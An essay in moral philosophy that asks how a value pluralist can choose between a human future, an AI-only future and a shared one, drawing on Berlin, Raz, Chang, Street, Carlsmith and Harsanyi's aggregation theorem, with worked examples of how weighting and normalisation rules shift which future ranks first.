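# Value pluralism and the choice between futures whose inhabitants have different values

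## Two futures and the values of those who live in them

Ethical value pluralism, as used here, is the view that the values of many different agents have standing and that no one set of values is uniquely correct. Pluralists still have to make choices, and some of those choices determine which agents will exist and what they will value. Suppose that the present generation can steer the long-term future in one of three directions. In the first, human descendants inherit the world, with values that people today would recognise. In the second, AI systems with values alien to human ones inherit it, and no humans remain. In the third, humans and AI systems share it. The inhabitants of each future would prefer their own. A pluralist who prefers any of the three therefore seems to side with some agents' values against those of others, which is awkward for someone who denies that any one set of values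 is uniquely correct.

An outcome, or future, is a complete way the world could go, including who lives in it and what they value. The evaluator is whoever ranks the outcomes, whether from inside one of them or from outside them all. Existing agents are those alive or running at the time of the choice. Most inhabitants of a distant future are not existing agents, which makes the problem different from ordinary disputes over whose wishes should prevail. A town council dividing a field between footballers and gardeners knows before it votes who wants what, but a choice between futures helps determine who will exist and what they will want.

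### Three things called pluralism

The best-known pluralist, the twentieth-century philosopher and historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, made a different claim. He held that there are many genuine values and that they conflict, as liberty does with equality and mercy with justice. He reached this view by rejecting what he called monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin, monists assume that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. In a short credo from 1994, quoted in an essay in the magazine Persuasion, Berlin wrote that knowledge can also conflict with happiness, as when a person learns of an incurable disease. He thought clearer thinking would not remove such conflicts because they are part of the nature of the values, so people must sometimes give up some of one value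 to have more of another.

Berlin also called values incommensurable. He seems to have meant that there is no common unit for measuring their relative importance in the abstract, and that no value always takes priority over the rest. Interpreters disagree about how strong a claim he intended. An older version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a moderate reading from a radical one. On the moderate reading, people lack a universal unit of measurement but can still judge between values case by case. On the radical reading, values cannot be compared at all, and a choice between them comes down to personal preference or an arbitrary leap. Even the moderate reading makes it hard to assign numbers to whole futures.

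Berlin's conflict is between goods, the things worth pursuing, and one person can face it alone, as a judge does when torn between justice and mercy. Whether many *agents* have standing is a separate question, and a person can believe that there are many goods without believing that many agents have standing, or the reverse. Someone may believe in a dozen irreducible goods and hold that an agent who cares for none of them has no claim on anybody. Someone else may think that only the satisfaction of preferences is good, and for that reason count the preferences of every agent.

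Berlin's pluralism doesn't extend easily to machines either. First Things' *The One and the Many* quotes him as writing that ends are "many but not infinitely many" and must lie within the human horizon, by which he meant roughly the range of conduct that people can make sense of in one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example that falls outside it, the worship of wood merely because it is wood. The paperclip maximiser, a stock example in discussions of AI, is an imagined agent whose only goal is as many paperclips as possible, and it looks much like the wood-worshipper. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, makes a similar but more general point that moral pluralism, unlike relativism, places rational constraints on what can count as a moral value.

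One strand of Berlin's thought might extend beyond human values. He called his position "objective pluralism" yet often wrote of values as human creations, and the older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two ways to reconcile these claims. On the first, a value is objective simply because it is a fact about those who hold it, so liberty is a value because people prize it and would be miserable without it. On the second, certain facts about human nature make liberty good for human beings. The first account seems to cover AI systems too, since their preferences would be facts about them, while the second leaves out alien agents. The entry treats the second as the firmer basis for Berlin's modest moral universalism and observes that the first lets in relativism, because any value that people actually pursue could then count as valid. Giving standing to the values of alien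 AI agents therefore requires an argument that Berlin did not supply.

The name is also used for political pluralism. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on value pluralism says that political pluralism usually begins with the observation that different value systems are in use in the world. The current version, *Value Pluralism* (2006), says that it concerns the restrictions that governments may put on people's freedom to act according to their values. A citizen can accept political pluralism and still think that the neighbours are wrong about nearly everything, since a case for toleration need not rest on the claim that values are plural. Some arguments for toleration do rest on that claim. Weinstock mentions the possibility that one society contains radically different but equally permissible moralities, which might justify keeping particular conceptions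 of the good life out of public policy. Either way, the question arises among people who already exist and have to live under the same laws.

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, have added a looser usage. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, reviewed projects with names such as collective, democratic or pluralistic alignment. These projects aim to bring the perspectives of many different people into the design of AI systems, but Kasirzadeh found that many of them are not based on any theory of value pluralism. Their developers decide whose opinions to collect, how to measure them and how to resolve conflicts, often without explaining why one method is more legitimate than another. As described, the projects consult a wider range of people but do not address whether an AI system's own values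 should count.

The pluralism at issue here concerns the standing of agents' values. An agent's values have standing if the agent's caring about something gives the evaluator some reason to take it into account, whatever the evaluator thinks of the thing itself. This does not settle which agents qualify or how much weight each agent's values should get. Impartiality across values is the stricter demand that the evaluator give equal weight to the values of every agent in some stated group. The group might be all existing agents, the inhabitants of one particular future, or all possible agents, including those that never exist. A pluralist can accept standing but reject equal weight, or accept equal weight for one of these groups but not the others.

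This pluralism also differs from plain relativism. Berlin's relativist thinks there is no more to say about a disagreement over human sacrifice than about one person liking white coffee and another liking it black. The political theorist Steven Lukes had a slogan for this attitude, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: "Liberalism for the liberals, cannibalism for the cannibals". If the slogan ever works, it works when the two groups can live apart. But only one future will happen, and an evaluator who has only assigned each group the values that are valid for it has not said which group should come into being.

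### Reasons, preferences and welfare

The disagreement over futures rests on an older one about what values are. Moral realism is the view that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone values. If it is true, the inhabitants of a future can be wrong about how good their world is, whether they are human descendants or AI agents. Subjectivism is the view that what an agent has reason to do depends on what that agent would value on reflection, with better information and clearer thought. Agents may still have different values after such reflection. A paperclip maximiser might correct all its factual errors and still want paperclips, and a subjectivist would have no independent standard by which to call it mistaken.

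Preference utilitarianism belongs on another level. It is the view that the best outcome is the one that most satisfies preferences, summed over agents. In symbols, if $p_i(X)$ stands for how far outcome $X$ satisfies the preferences of agent $i$, the preference utilitarian ranks outcomes by the total

$$\sum_i p_i(X).$$

Realists and subjectivists can both adopt this formula. A realist might think that satisfied preferences are the only thing that is good regardless of what anyone values, and a subjectivist might find, on reflection, that they care most about other agents getting what they want. The formula is incomplete until someone specifies which agents $i$ ranges over and how to put their preferences on a common scale.

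It also depends on preferences, which differ from welfare, meaning what is good for the agent who has them. Suppose a man wants his sister not to suffer, but she lives abroad and they have lost touch for good. If she recovers from a painful illness, his preference is satisfied, though he never hears of it. Her recovery is good from his point of view, but his own life feels no different, and most people would hesitate to say that it was good *for him*. The two kinds of good would always coincide only for an entirely selfish agent.

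Let $w_i(X)$ stand for how good outcome $X$ is for agent $i$. Like $p_i$, it assigns one number to each agent in each outcome, but an evaluator has to obtain the two in different ways. On the usual view, what an agent would prefer on reflection is a fact about that agent, even if it is hard to discover. To assign the welfare numbers, the evaluator needs a theory of what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about which theory is right. Hedonists count pleasure and the absence of pain. Defenders of an "objective list" add such things as friendship, knowledge and achievement. Others identify welfare with getting what one wants. If they include everything a person wants, $w_i$ and $p_i$ become the same number, and the sister's unseen recovery counts as a benefit to her brother after all. The two numbers can still differ if only what a person wants for himself is included.

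An evaluator who is impartial about welfare cares equally about everyone's $w_i$. With everything else held fixed, such an evaluator does not mind whether Anna has 10 and Bill 20, or Anna 20 and Bill 10. Impartiality across values requires equal treatment of the $p_i$, and an evaluator can be impartial about welfare without being impartial across values. Suppose a dying botanist wants above all for a certain forest to survive. A donor can pay for a more comfortable hospital room or for the protection of the forest, which she will never see again, and she asks for the forest. If the donor is a hedonist who wants to do what is best for her, he buys the room. He would do the same for any other patient, so he shows no favouritism, but he has put his own view of what makes a life good above hers. A realist donor may reply that he is right about welfare and she is wrong. A subjectivist donor cannot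 say that in the same sense, because he chose his theory of welfare by consulting his own values.

Among humans the practical difference is often small, because most people want health, comfort and company for themselves and for those they love. With alien agents it could be very large. The paperclip maximiser wants paperclips to exist, whether or not it benefits from them, and it would accept being melted down if its metal made more paperclips than it could produce intact. If it also has no feelings, a hedonist would see no welfare in it to promote, but someone who counts preferences would still count its very strong preference for paperclips.

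A person's values and welfare also differ in how they apply to outcomes in which that person is absent. People have preferences about worlds they will not live in, and many write wills and plant slow-growing trees because of those preferences. It is much less clear whether a world can be good or bad for someone who never exists in it. It therefore makes sense to ask how a future without humans rates by human values, even if no human is there to benefit or be harmed.

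### The three futures in numbers

The table gives a population and two scores for each of the three futures: human (H), AI (A) and shared (S).

| Future | Human inhabitants | AI inhabitants | Score by human values | Score by AI values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 10 billion | none | 1 | 0 |
| S | 5 billion | 50 billion | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A | none | 100 billion | 0 | 1 |

The numbers are made up and are not a forecast of how many people or AI systems there will be, or of what either will want. AI agents outnumber humans in the example because software is easy to copy, and the ratio is ten to one to keep the arithmetic simple.

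The scores measure preferences, not welfare. The 0 in the row for A means that this future contains nothing that human values rate highly, not that humans suffer there, since none exist. A score of 1 means that none of the three futures is better by the values in question. For each group taken alone, the 0.7 means that its members would be indifferent between having S for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of their favourite future and a 30 per cent chance of the one they like least.

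The columns simplify in two ways. First, they present "human values" as a single set and the AI agents as unanimous, although Berlin's point was that even one person's values conflict. The second simplification is more serious: both columns use the same scale. The gamble gives a meaning to 0.7 within each group, but it does not show that a human's 0.7 amounts to as much as an AI agent's, or that the distance from 0 to 1 matters equally to both. Anyone who adds human scores to AI scores has to assume some exchange rate between them, and the table's one-for-one rate will then come under question.

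## The argument that every preference favours some values

Even S, which looks like a fair compromise between the human and AI columns of the table, does not suit everyone. An agent who wanted a world with only one kind of inhabitant, and did not mind which, would think it the worst of the three. The suspicion that no preference between futures is innocent leads to an argument with five premises:

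1. The evaluator must rank the futures or treat them as equally good.
2. Any such ranking, even one that puts all the futures level, rests on some standard.
3. Every standard agrees more with some agents' values than with others'.
4. No standard has authority that is independent of all agents' values.
5. To favour some agents' values without such authority is arbitrary.

If all five premises are true, any preference between the futures is arbitrary, and so is the view that they are equally good. But "favour" and "arbitrary" have more than one meaning here, and the first premise leaves out a possibility that philosophers have debated for decades. These problems are easy to miss on a quick reading, when each premise sounds reasonable.

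### Refusing to rank

Two futures might not be equally good even though neither is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* includes a small-scale example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, any slight improvement to the legal career, such as a little more pay, would make it the better choice. But a little more pay does not seem to settle the matter, so the careers were not equally good.

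The same reasoning could apply to H and A. Let H+ be the human future with one more great composer. An evaluator who takes both sets of values seriously may find neither H nor A better, and may also deny that H+ is better than A. In that case H and A are not equal either, so the evaluator has no ranking of them.

Not everyone accepts this reasoning. One of the careers may be better without anyone knowing it. The philosopher John Broome and others think that "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so it may be indeterminate which career is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". She asks whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields differ too much for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than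 the one before, from Michelangelo down to a hack. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hack, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that if one sculptor is comparable with Mozart, a slightly better one must be too. If so, Mozart and Michelangelo are also comparable.

The lack of a common unit doesn't make two things incomparable either. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang gives the example of justice and mercy, which no single unit measures. A policy of proportionate punishment still does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's mercy in not writing a ticket. So values could still be ranked even if, as Berlin claims, they have no common measure.

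Chang also points out that two things can be compared only in some respect. Apples are worse than oranges for preventing scurvy, and H is plainly better than A by human values. Anyone who calls H and A incomparable has to say in what respect, and "by the values of all the agents concerned" is too vague unless they specify the agents.

Raz's view suggests that if H and A really are incomparable, the evaluator may choose either. He thought that people face such choices all the time. Bridges (2023), *Beyond Rationalism*, quotes him as saying that an agent normally finds "more than one response supported by reasons", with none supported more than the rest. Raz (1999), *Incommensurability and agency*, concludes that reasons alone cannot explain what people want. Chang (2012), *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, illustrates his view with a choice between a banana and a pear. If the reasons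 for each are incomparable, both are eligible and a person may take whichever they want.

Chang objects that Raz treats practical reason too much like the law, which permits people to brush their teeth as often as they like because it has no rule on the subject. In her view, practical reason covers everything people do intentionally, so a lack of guidance from it does not amount to permission. She distinguishes "picking" between two equally good options, when there is enough reason for either, from "plumping" between incomparable options, when reasons have run out. She doubts that life's hardest choices involve plumping, partly because people making them feel that they are acting for reasons.

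Raz's more permissive view has an awkward consequence for successive choices. Planners who find H and A incomparable might steer towards H, switch to A, and then switch to H−, a slightly worse version of the human future that they also find incomparable with A. They could defend each step, yet they would end up with something worse than H. Broome answers that people may change their minds if they disown the earlier choice. He finds such cases puzzling only if people endorse both decisions at the same time.

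None of this allows the evaluator to avoid choosing. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. She may be right that nothing justifies choosing one child over the other, but refusing is also an option, and it is the worst one. An evaluator who declines to steer the long-term future likewise leaves it to other people or to chance. If A is what happens when nobody intervenes, declining to steer has the same result as choosing A. There may be good reasons to decline, for example that no single person has the right to decide for everyone, but that reason is itself a standard for choosing.

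The first premise is therefore too strong about what the evaluator must believe. The argument works almost as well with a weaker premise, that the evaluator's conduct, including inaction, may help to determine which future comes about. Incomparability still affects how one describes the choice. Someone who selects H without thinking it better than A has not claimed that human values deserve more weight, even though the result suits humans.

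### Favouring in result and in justification

A person can rank futures without consulting any principle. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes someone who refuses to systematise and does whatever seems reasonable in each case. That person's verdicts still form a pattern, and an observer can ask whose values the pattern matches. If a pattern is enough to count as a standard, the second premise is true but has very little content. In particular, it does not show that the person chose the pattern in order to favour anyone.

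Whether every standard agrees more with some agents than with others depends on which agents are compared. Suppose an evaluator takes the table at face value and gives the human and AI columns equal weight. S then scores 0.7 and H and A score 0.5 each, so S comes first and H and A tie. This ranking agrees with the humans and the AI agents to the same extent. The humans agree that S is better than A but would put H above S, while the AI agents agree that S is better than H but would put A above S. Neither group would accept the tie.

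With more agents this balance disappears. Three futures can be ranked in six ways without ties, and each ranking has an exact opposite. A standard that produces one of these rankings agrees with one possible agent about every pair of futures and with the opposite agent about none. Allowing ties does not avoid favouring some agents, because a standard that ranks all three futures equally agrees best with an agent who is indifferent between them. The premise is true if "agents" means all possible agents, but it can be false of a smaller group.

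Even where it is true that every preference favours some values, this concerns only results. A standard favours some values in result if the ranking it produces agrees more with those values than with others. An evaluator favours them in justification by giving them more weight as reasons for the ranking. When a football referee awards a penalty for handball, the decision helps the attacking side, but the referee has not favoured that side in justification if they would have awarded a penalty for the same offence at the other end.

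The evaluator who weighted the columns equally passes a similar test, because S still comes first by the same margin if the human and AI scores are swapped. An agent who hates mixed worlds is disappointed, but the verdict didn't depend on anyone marking down that agent's values, although nobody counted them either. An evaluator who multiplied the human column by ten because it was human would fail the test.

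The comparison is limited because a referee applies rules that both teams accepted before the match, while someone evaluating futures must also choose the rules. One possible rule gives equal weight to the two columns, and another gives equal weight to each inhabitant. Someone could choose whichever rule selects the future they want, so an evaluation can pass the swap test under a rule that was chosen unfairly.

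### Contingent values and arbitrary choices

The last premise is persuasive largely because people confuse values that could have been different with values that are arbitrary. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) describes how different human values might have been. If people had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt that the situation called for killing another man's offspring, and the mothers might not have held it against them. If people had evolved more like social insects, they might have cared about their own survival only as far as it served the community.

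Human values are in this sense contingent, but contingent values need not lead to arbitrary choices. If a doctor took up medicine because of a chance conversation at school, that doesn't make her decision to treat the sickest patient first arbitrary. Treating patients in alphabetical order would be arbitrary, because she would be treating them differently without a relevant difference between them.

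Carlsmith discusses a standard puzzle that shows how people can be arbitrary by their own standards. Many people think it wrong to let a nearby child drown in order to save an expensive suit. They also think it permissible to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and they can find no morally significant difference between the two cases. Anyone who holds all three views is inconsistent, because they treat the cases differently while admitting that nothing relevant separates them. They can remove the conflict by giving up any one of the three.

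It is unclear why a subjectivist should mind inconsistency. Carlsmith reports that some of his realist friends would stop caring about consistency if they came to believe there was no objective moral truth. One possible answer is that some people happen to like consistency, but he thinks this fits poorly with how philosophers behave, since they treat consistency as a fixed requirement and do not weigh it against their other wishes. Whatever the right explanation, the demand to treat like cases alike is itself a standard. Pluralists accept it, but a paperclip maximiser need not, except where inconsistency would leave it with fewer paperclips. By the argument's own reasoning, the complaint against arbitrariness also favours some agents' values.

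People also call a selection "arbitrary" when reasons do not settle it, as in picking and plumping. George (1992) reports that another legal philosopher, R. George Wright, brought this charge against the view that basic values are incommensurable. Wright argued that, on this view, people would ordinarily have no conclusive moral reason to interrupt their recreational coffee drinking to carry out a rescue. This would be a strong objection if incommensurability implied it. But as Chang's example of justice and mercy showed, values can be compared without a common unit, and people do not need such a unit to decide in favour of the rescue.

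Picking is often harmless, as when a shopper takes one of two identical tins. But when a choice affects agents with standing, those who lose out can reasonably ask why it went against them. An evaluator who prefers H to A can answer, for example, that H contains friendship and music while A contains neither. The AI agents may object that this difference isn't relevant. If the evaluator can only show its relevance by appeal to an authority outside all agents' values, and there is no such authority, then the objection applies equally to every choice, including the choice to give everyone's values equal weight, so it gives nobody a reason to be more impartial.

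### Authority independent of what anyone values

If moral realism is true, the fourth premise is false, because an evaluator could rank futures by the moral facts. The ranking would still agree more with some agents than with others, but that would not make it biased, just as a correct answer in arithmetic is not biased towards the people who agree with it.

Street's evolutionary argument challenges this defence. It begins with the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Creatures with the opposite values would have walked off cliffs and attacked their young. Street thinks the influence was indirect. Selection acted on inherited, wordless tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed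 its chicks, and similar tendencies later shaped the judgements people put into words. She concedes that this evolutionary account is partly speculative and that her argument depends on its being roughly right.

Realists then have to say how this process relates to the moral facts. If there is no relation, Street argues, most human values are probably wrong, just as a boat bound for Bermuda but steered by the wind and tides would arrive only by luck. A realist may reply that people have been reflecting on their values for thousands of years and can correct them. Street answers that reflection always tests some values against others, so if most values are wrong, the ones people use to check the rest are probably wrong too.

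The other possibility is that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise moral facts. Street quotes a suggestion by the British philosopher Derek Parfit that humans were selected for responding to reasons much as cheetahs were selected for speed. She treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a rival explains the evidence better. On the rival account, the judgement that we should help those who have helped us is useful in the same way as the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. It links a situation to a response that tended to leave more descendants, and it can do this whether or not it is true. Street prefers this account because it does not rely on moral facts, is clearer, and better explains why people have these values and not others.

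Realists still defend their view. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Another reply, *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can safely deny any relation between evolution and the moral facts if a certain normative claim is true, and can safely assert one if it is false. Either way, according to the paper, Street's dilemma adds nothing to the doubts that realists already faced about moral knowledge. A course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), sets out a common objection that her reasoning would also undermine realism about reasons for belief. Many people who can accept that reasons for action depend on attitudes find it absurd to say the same about reasons for belief.

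These replies may succeed in defending moral realism, but they don't show which future is best. If moral facts exist and people can sometimes know them, a choice between H and A could be non-arbitrary. Even so, the person choosing needs grounds for thinking that her own standard is the true one. Her feeling of certainty is not enough, since an agent with opposite values could be just as certain.

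Agreement might supply the missing grounds. Parfit thought that people who knew all the relevant facts, considered the arguments carefully and were free from distorting influences would come to hold similar views about what matters. If all agents converged, the two columns of the table would match after enough reflection. Even a subjectivist could then rank the futures without favouring any agent's considered values over another's.

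It is hard to see why convergence should extend so far. If Street is right that reflection tests values against other values, then the values an agent ends up with depend partly on those it began with, and a paperclip maximiser begins with only one. Agreement among humans might show only that they start with similar values. Carlsmith also worries about defining moral truth as whatever reflection leads to. Reflection might veer towards "maximize bricks!" and, on that definition, bricks would be what matters.

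A more modest proposal relies on a single value, that suffering is bad for whoever experiences it, whatever else they believe. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, imagines a universe that contains nothing but a mouse in pain. The mouse can't think that it wants the pain to stop, but the pain still matters to it. Street rejects realism about the badness of pain. She defines realism as the view that facts about value hold independently of all evaluative attitudes, including unreflective ones. Realists can answer that this definition is too strict. Disliking a sensation may be part of what makes it painful, and the pain's badness could depend on that dislike without depending on what anyone believes about it.

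Suffering is bad, which is a good reason to avoid futures that contain a great deal of it. But this doesn't rank H, S and A, because nothing in the table indicates that any of them contains suffering. To rank them, an evaluator would need a stronger claim, such as hedonism. Many agents want other things more than pleasure or the absence of suffering. Tomasik mentions people who would refuse to enter a machine that offered them bliss, and a monk who fasts for two weeks to pursue a higher calling. A hedonist couldn't justify overriding their wishes by the badness of suffering alone, because the monk can agree that hunger is bad for him and still want to fast.

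Tomasik also tries to build a standard from agents' own values. He starts with a lifeless universe, in which nothing seems to matter. He then adds Chris, who cares only about building domino towers, and suggests that in a sense it is now ethical for Chris to build them. He next adds Dorothy, whose only goal is to prevent domino towers. If she cares twice as strongly as Chris, Tomasik would give her view twice the weight, and there should be no towers. Extending the method to any finite number of agents gives preference utilitarianism.

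This method is appealing because no outsider decides what is worth wanting, but somebody still has to decide that every want counts according to its strength. Neither Chris nor Dorothy has agreed to that. Chris cares about towers, not about a fair balance between himself and Dorothy. "Twice as strongly" also requires a common scale for their preferences, which is the exchange rate assumed in the table.

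### Carlsmith's dilemma

The hedonist's and the preference utilitarian's standards are both meant to help other agents impartially. Carlsmith argues that anyone with this aim faces a dilemma, and that it is sharpest for subjectivists. Someone with this aim can promote what they themselves think is good for others, but this imposes their own will to some degree. Or they can give others what those others would want on reflection, but then they must help bring about things they themselves find worthless or terrible.

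Carlsmith makes the case against imposing with two examples. In the first, a benefactor can either send him a ticket for a luxury cruise or raise by 5 per cent the chance that humanity one day creates a utopia, which he would never see. Carlsmith asks for the better chance of utopia. On most theories of welfare, a benefactor who cares only about his welfare will send the ticket. This would annoy Carlsmith, and he finds it strange that an act done for his sake would annoy him. The hedonist donor who bought the botanist a more comfortable room made the same kind of choice.

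The other example involves Bob and Sally. Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too. An altruist can give five units of pleasure to each of them, or nine units to Sally and none to Bob. A hedonist who adds up pleasure chooses the equal division, because it produces ten units instead of nine. Sally prefers the second option, and so does Bob if he cares enough about her. If he values a unit of her pleasure $s$ times as much as a unit of his own, the equal division is worth $5 + 5s$ to him and the second option is worth $9s$, so he prefers the second option whenever $s$ is greater than 1.25. The hedonistic altruist, acting for the good of Bob and Sally, then chooses an option that neither of them wants, and further reflection would not change their minds.

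A realist altruist can claim to know better than Bob and Sally what is good for them, as a realist donor could with the botanist, although it may still be wrong to overrule them. Carlsmith compares a subjectivist altruist, who can't make that claim, to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees, offering his trees to farmers who would rather grow something else.

The conflict is usually milder than these examples suggest. Most people like pleasure, friendship and knowledge, and would rather receive them than nothing. An altruist could also promise to give people only things that they want. Carlsmith thinks that part of the objection would remain. If a grandmother buys a boy a guide to wildflowers when he would much rather have a games console, he may be glad of the present, but she has still ranked his wishes by her own values. The gap could be far wider with alien agents,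 who might want almost nothing that a human altruist would choose to give.

The alternative is to give others what they most want. The boy gets his console, Carlsmith gets his better chance of utopia, and Sally gets all nine units. But the altruist then has no say in what people want, and has to count a wish for paperclip factories or for somebody's suffering along with the rest. Carlsmith finds that harder to accept than some degree of imposition. Anyone who prefers to satisfy wants must first decide whose wants count.

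## Counting the values of everyone who exists now

The people and AI systems that exist at the time of the choice are the obvious group to start with. They have actual preferences, which many can report, and they can object if ignored. Few humans alive today will see the distant future, but they can still care about it. An evaluator could therefore ask every existing agent to rate H, S and A, add up the ratings, and choose the future with the highest total.

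Adding isn't obviously right. The evaluator could instead choose the future whose lowest rating from any agent is highest, or give extra weight to agents who get little of what they want. The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known argument for adding in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. There are three main assumptions, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state roughly as follows:

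1. Each individual's ranking of prospects obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking obeys them too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The axioms require a ranking to cover every pair of prospects and to contain no cycles. Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into each of two prospects must not change which of the two is better, and no outcome may be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. An agent whose ranking meets these conditions always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The 0.7 for S in the table is a utility of this kind.

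From these assumptions it follows that the overall value of an outcome $X$ is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

$$V(X) = \sum_i a_i u_i(X), \quad a_i > 0.$$

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove a small case with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 for each and a coconut has utility 0. An apple has utility $a$ for Ann, and a strawberry has utility $s$ for Bob. The overall value is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. The task is to find $x$, the overall value if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

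In one coin toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann has the same chance of an apple in both tosses, and Bob has the same chance of a strawberry, so by the third assumption the two tosses are equally good.

Now let $w$ be the overall value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and let $v$ be the value of the reverse. For Ann, an apple is as good as a chance $a$ of a banana and otherwise a coconut, so an apple for her and a coconut for Bob must be worth $aw$ overall. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann must be worth $sv$. Since the two coin tosses are equally good,

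$$\tfrac{1}{2}x = \tfrac{1}{2}aw + \tfrac{1}{2}sv, \quad \text{so} \quad x = aw + sv.$$

The proof explains why the evaluator should add, but it doesn't determine $w$ and $v$. Bananas for both are worth 1, so $w$ and $v$ can be any positive numbers that sum to 1. The evaluator could set both at 0.5, or set Ann's weight at 0.99, and still satisfy all three assumptions. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts this criticism. Harsanyi's theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

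The weights can determine which future ranks first. Suppose that 8 billion humans and 8 billion AI agents exist. If everyone has a weight of 1, S ranks first. If each AI agent instead has a weight of 0.1, H ranks first, and if each has a weight of 10, A ranks first. All three rankings are consistent with the theorem.

To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, by which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who is at which level of well-being. To apply this principle, an evaluator must already know when two individuals are at the same level. In another argument, Harsanyi imagines an observer who has an equal chance of taking anyone's place, along with that person's tastes. The essay *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his conclusion that social welfare is then the arithmetical mean of everyone's utilities. But the observer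 must still compare being a human who gets H with being an AI agent that gets A, and the evaluator needs the same comparison to apply the principle of impartiality.

The assumptions are open to dispute. Someone who thinks H and A are incomparable will reject the requirement that a ranking cover every pair. The third assumption is a problem when agents disagree about the facts. Suppose humans and AI agents are each 80 per cent confident of winning a contest for control of the future, and the loser gets nothing it values. Both groups prefer the contest to S, because 0.8 is more than 0.7, although at least one group must be overconfident. Greaves mentions a similar objection by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who hold that individuals have authority over their own tastes but not over empirical questions. The theorem avoids the problem by using the same probabilities for everyone, but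 real humans and AI systems might not share the same probabilities.

### Putting preferences on one scale

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* points out that a utility function has no natural unit. The evaluator therefore needs a rule for weighing a unit of a human's utility against a unit of an AI agent's.

One such rule gives everyone the same range. The post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* calls it max-min normalisation. The evaluator rescales each agent's utilities so that the best option scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Another rule gives everyone the same variance, a measure of how widely an agent's scores are spread around their average. If $m_i$ is agent $i$'s average score over the options and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, the two rules are

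$$\frac{u_i(X) - \min u_i}{\max u_i - \min u_i} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{u_i(X) - m_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The table of futures already uses equal range. Equal variance would give the same exchange rate, because the human and AI columns contain the same three numbers in a different order.

The two rules can select different futures when the list of options is longer. Suppose the evaluator adds 97 futures with only human inhabitants. Humans rate 48 of them at 1 and the other 49 at 0, and the AI agents rate all 97 at 0. Everyone's scores still run from 0 to 1, so equal range doesn't change the weights. Under equal variance, an AI agent counts about four times as much as a human, because the human scores have a standard deviation of about 0.50, while almost all the AI scores are 0 and their standard deviation is about 0.12. With 8 billion humans and 6 billion AI agents, equal range selects S and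 equal variance selects A.

Equal variance thus favours agents who care about one or two options and are indifferent among the rest. Equal range favours agents who see large differences between almost all the options, since each of those differences can count as much as another agent's single concern. A defender of equal variance can say that an agent with strong views on everything ought to have less influence on each question. The abstract of *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that equal variance is the most plausible way of giving everyone an equal say.

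Even so, it is odd that adding 97 futures nobody has chosen moves the verdict from S to A when no agent has changed its mind about either. Equal range has the same weakness. Suppose we add a future that humans dread, as far below A as A is below H, and that AI agents rate at 0. The human scale must now stretch down to include it, so the human gap between H and A shrinks from 1 to 0.5. Humans lose half their influence on the original choice because a worse future was added to the comparison.

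According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, unless one agent dictates the result, no rule of this type that respects unanimous preferences is independent of irrelevant alternatives, and none is immune to lying. For example, with 8 billion humans and 5 billion AI agents, S beats H by 9.1 to 8, but if the humans pretend to rate S at 0, its total falls to 3.5 and H wins. The post describes an attempt to find a principled rule, made jointly with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, and says that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

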